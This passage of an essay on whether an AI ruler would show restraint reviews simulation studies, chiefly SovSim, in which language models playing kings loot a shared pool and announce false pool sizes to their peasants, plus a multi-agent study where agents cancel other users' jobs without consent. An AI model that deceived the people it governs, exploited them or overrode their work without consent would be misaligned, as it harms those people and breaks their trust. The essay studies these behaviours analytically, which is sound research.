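The need for workers restrained human rulers too. Spanish officials believed that only highland people could survive heavy labour in mines more than 4,000 metres above sea level, so they could not easily replace the men lost to this work. If machines could have mined the silver, the Crown would have lost its main reason to limit how many men it conscripted, but it would also have had no need to conscript any.

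Death shortened human rulers' time horizons, but it also gave their subjects a chance of something better. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. Mao's successors abandoned collective farming within a few years of his death in 1976. If either man had been ageless and kept the same aims, his subjects might have waited indefinitely for those changes.

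## What language models do when given a ruler's power

Nobody has yet lived under an AI ruler, so the nearest evidence comes from simulations in which language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play a ruler and his subjects. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested eleven models in a game called SovSim. One copy of a model plays a king and three other copies play peasants. The king can take everything the peasants leave, and they cannot remove him, but he can earn far more over the whole game by holding back than by looting.

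### Why the king should hold back

The four players share a pool worth $120. In each round, each peasant takes up to $30 without seeing the others' choices. The king sees what they took and then takes as much of the remainder as he likes. Whatever is left doubles before the next round, up to $120, but if less than $12 is left, the pool is gone for good. The game lasts at most twelve rounds.

In each round, a player earns a third of what he takes plus a quarter of what all four players leave in the pool:

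payoff = (amount taken)/3 + (amount left)/4

A dollar left in the pool therefore pays each of the four players 25 cents, while a dollar taken out pays the king 33 cents. By taking it, the king gains about 8 cents and the three peasants lose a total of 75 cents.

Suppose the peasants take nothing. A king who empties the pool earns 40, but only once. If he instead takes 60 and leaves 60, he earns 20 + 15, or 35, and the pool is full again in the next round. If he does this for eleven rounds and empties the pool in the twelfth, he earns 425 in total.

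Looting in the first round thus gains the king only 5 and costs him all his later income. If the game went on forever, Thompson's condition for restraint would require a discount factor of only 0.125, compared with 0.737 in the earlier tax example, so even a very impatient king should hold back.

But the king cannot always save the pool. If each peasant takes 30 in the first round, only 30 is left. Even if the king takes none of it, the pool starts the second round at 60, and the peasants can take all of that too.

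### What the kings did

Borah also ran a version with four equal players and another in which a "boss" moves last but can take no more than $30. In a fourth version, the king announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and may lie about it. Each model played each version five times. The table shows how often the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who can lie |
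|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All eleven models | 95% | 65% | 27% | 13% |

GPT-4o's king behaved much as Olson would expect. In one game the king took nothing in the first round, explaining that he wanted to encourage the peasants to hold back too. In the games Borah examined most closely, the king took about $15 in the eleventh round and about $75 in the twelfth, after noting that he no longer needed to think about sustainability.

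That last decision suggests that the king had been protecting his future income rather than the peasants. By taking 75 instead of 15, he gained 5, while the three peasants lost 15 each. A king who gave the peasants' earnings even a ninth of the weight he gave his own would have had no reason to take more.

GPT-5's pools always survived under a boss but lasted fewer than four rounds on average under a king. The subjects' behavior differed more than the ruler's. By Borah's figures, the king took about $26 in the first round, slightly less than the roughly $30 the boss took each round, but the peasants took almost $16 each, compared with about $9 for the boss's workers. GPT-5's peasants often argued that the king might empty the pool, so they should take what they could be sure of. The limit on the boss seems to have helped partly by giving the workers less reason to expect the pool to be emptied.

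The same distrust ruined some of o3's games. In one, every peasant reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they all took the maximum. Yet in another, o3's king calculated that an extra dollar would earn him only about 8 cents, and took just enough to leave 60. Olson's point that nobody can rely on an absolute ruler's promises applies here, because a king gains little from restraint if his subjects don't expect it.

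When Gemini-3.1-Flash's king could not lie, he took more than a quarter of the sustainable amount in only one round out of twelve, even though every peasant exceeded that share in every round. When he could lie, he exceeded his share every time, and the pool ran out after three rounds in all five games. The peasants' distrust cannot explain this result, because they never exceeded their share in those games. The power to lie should have made restraint easier, since a king who understates the pool can persuade the peasants to take less.

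Borah checked the announcements of six models playing king and found that they gave a false figure for the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low. The instructions said the figure did not need to be true, which may have encouraged the lying. Not every lie served to exploit the peasants, since in one game o3's king announced $80 when the pool held $120, and then took nothing.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) gave elected leaders a similar opportunity to misreport. But rival leaders could accuse them of lying, and figures for earlier harvests later became available. SovSim's king has no rival who might expose or replace him.

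### Knowing the better policy and following it

SovSim builds on GovSim, an earlier simulation in which five equal players shared a resource such as a fishery. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54 percent of games, and that communication between the players was important for success. Borah attributes most of GovSim's failures to the models' inability to foresee the long-term effects of what they took.

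That explanation does not fit SovSim. Borah separately tested six of the models on the reasoning that the game requires. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions on sustainability. All six models scored between 92 and 96 percent on choosing between taking the maximum at once and following a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds.

As king, GPT-4o-mini took an average of $73 in the first round and ended every game immediately. In one game, the peasants left $78 and the king took $72 after comparing only that month's payoffs. Its payoff was 25.5. Taking $18 would have given it a payoff of 21 and a full pool for the next round.

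Thompson's argument depends on a capable AI system acting on its long-run interest. SovSim shows that a model can identify the policy that yields the most in the long run and still not follow it when it has the power to choose. GPT-5, though newer, failed in every game in which GPT-4o's king succeeded.

But SovSim is a poor test of how a system would act if its goal were the largest total. The instructions included a formula for each player's payoff "this month" but no goal of maximizing earnings over the year. They explained that the pool doubled, but not that it disappeared if less than $12 was left. As king, GPT-4o-mini may have maximized the only payoff the instructions described. The models also had no use for the money and lost nothing when the pool collapsed.

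A system trained to maximize revenue over many years, much as Zheng and colleagues trained their tax planner to maximize its score, might restrain itself where GPT-4o-mini did not. SovSim instead shows what models do when someone gives them power without a clear goal. That matters if people gradually hand decisions to AI systems without settling what those systems should aim for.

Borah also found that pools ran out sooner when kings took a larger share of the remainder, with a correlation of −0.86 across the eleven models. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because a king who takes nearly everything in the first round ends the game. It does not show that the king caused every pool to run out.

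Five games per version is also very few. Borah ran the models at the setting that makes their answers least random, and some had the same survival time and total payoff in all five games, so those games may be little more than one observation. The results are weaker evidence about newer systems, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025.

The results do not seem to depend on the word "king". Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels such as "Agent D" and retested the best and worst OpenAI models. GPT-4o still kept the pool going in every game, and GPT-4o-mini still emptied it almost at once.

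### What human kings did

Borah took the game from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), an experiment with 280 people recruited at two American universities and put in groups of four. The payoffs were the same as in SovSim, but each group played only one round. The human kings therefore had no future income to protect, and a purely selfish king would have emptied the pool.

Human kings took most, but on average not all, of what they could. The 19 kings took about $48 of the roughly $70 that the peasants left. The peasants also took more than people in groups of equals did, and groups with a king earned less overall. Giving one player this power made cooperation worse among people, as it did among language models.

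Human kings took about $48, which was $18.16 more than the $30 limit that everyone else faced. The kings played by GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 all took much less than that, while those played by GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B took more. Borah mistook the $18.16 for the total, and so concluded that GPT-4o's king, who took $17.40 in the first round, was the closest to human behaviour. Even with the correct figure, the comparison is unfair to the people, because the models had eleven more rounds to think about.

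Cox and colleagues also tested a version with the same possible payoffs but a different starting point. Each player began with private money and could contribute some of it to a shared fund, and the king could then take from that fund. Kings took an average of 63 cents from the fund, compared with $18.16 from the common pool.

Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity. People who contribute their own money have been generous to the king, whereas people who draw on a common pool have left him with less than he started with. Olson's bandit would behave the same way in both versions. People in the king's role evidently cared how the money got there, and an AI ruler might likewise take more if it regarded a country's wealth as a common pool rather than as other people's property.

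### One agent that serves everyone

A single AI coordinator acting for all users has sometimes produced better results than a team of agents that each act for one user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements using newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on tasks such as booking patients into a full clinic and ordering a shared meal.

In one set of tasks, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while a team whose members could message one another achieved 30 percent. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32 and 12 percent. When several people shared an order or booking, the coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the team.

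The teams' difficulties look much like those Olson described in large societies. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything about the budget fell from 66 to 10 percent. Paliskara and colleagues think this is consistent with no agent taking responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. The coordinator had to consider everyone's jobs, so it may seem to have had an encompassing interest.

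But it had no stake in the result, because it received no share of the users' gains. In the example that Paliskara and colleagues print in full, its instructions end with "Do your best for everyone". It could also see every user's request, while each team member began with only its own user's. Its instructions and full information could explain its success.

Further experiments support this explanation. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent in the team to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from relatives and finish each booking before ending the call. The team of Opus 5 agents then succeeded in 95 percent of cases, up from 71 percent, compared with 84 percent for the coordinator. The agents still served separate patients, so the team improved through better instructions and did not need a ruler with a share in the outcome.

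A test of encompassing interest would have to let the coordinator gain at the users' expense. For example, the coordinator might have its own jobs that needed the same computing budget, and receive more computing power the next day if the users' work went well. Olson's theory predicts that it would then take some of the budget for itself but leave the users enough to keep the supply growing.

The budget tasks gave agents some power over one another, because any agent could cancel anyone's jobs. Another AI model judged that Opus 5 never stopped or cut back another user's work without consent. Sonnet 5 did so about 0.6 times per run, and the GPT and Qwen models did so between about 4 and 7 times. Runs with this kind of interference usually produced better results overall, so an agent that overrides others may raise a group's total output while leaving some of its members worse off.

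### How patient language models are

Restraint also depends on how much a ruler values future income. Researchers have tried to measure this in language models by asking them to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models $1,000 immediately or various amounts after a delay of between 1 and 60 months. They worked out how large the later sum had to be before a model would wait for it. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a sum A after a delay D is worth

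A/(1 + kD)

where a larger k means less patience. With a constant discount factor, each extra year of waiting reduces the value by the same proportion. With hyperbolic discounting, the first year reduces it most. People often discount in this way, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

They took this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future. But a hyperbolic discounter also breaks its own plans, much like the fishery planner who keeps putting off the stock's recovery. Suppose k is 1 per year and a ruler can take 100 in ten years or 120 in eleven. Today, these are worth about 9.1 and 10, so the ruler plans to wait for the 120. Ten years later, the 100 is available immediately, while the 120 is still a year away and worth only 60, so the ruler takes the 100.

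In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire and found that they discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. Taken literally, and assuming delays are counted in days, as is usual for this questionnaire, these rates make $100 in a year worth between about $39 and $63 today, compared with about $17 for people. The models were still far less patient than Thompson expects an ageless machine to be.

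There are good reasons not to take such figures literally. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices fit no normal pattern of discounting, since a larger reward for waiting did not consistently make them more willing to wait. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models with inconsistent answers from their main analysis. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' study, step-by-step reasoning made one small model less patient and a slightly larger one more patient.

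The models may also be imitating human answers. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a user asked a model to explain its choices. The model replied that it had no use for money and had estimated how a typical impatient person would choose. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but if this one was right, its choices are weak evidence of how patiently it would rule.

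Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, when the money would be useful only if it arrived within one to five years. A small Qwen model chose the useless later sum about half the time. Only leading models, such as o3, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time, but the smaller Claude models relied on a crude rule that failed over longer periods. Whatever its discount factor, a ruler must be able to take deadlines into account to act on its long-run interest.

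Rios-Sialer and colleagues could make the small Qwen model favour either the near or the distant future by altering its internal activity while it was running. At one setting, its odds of preferring the long-term option rose to 3.4 times their original level. The change did not depend on how long the model could expect to exist.
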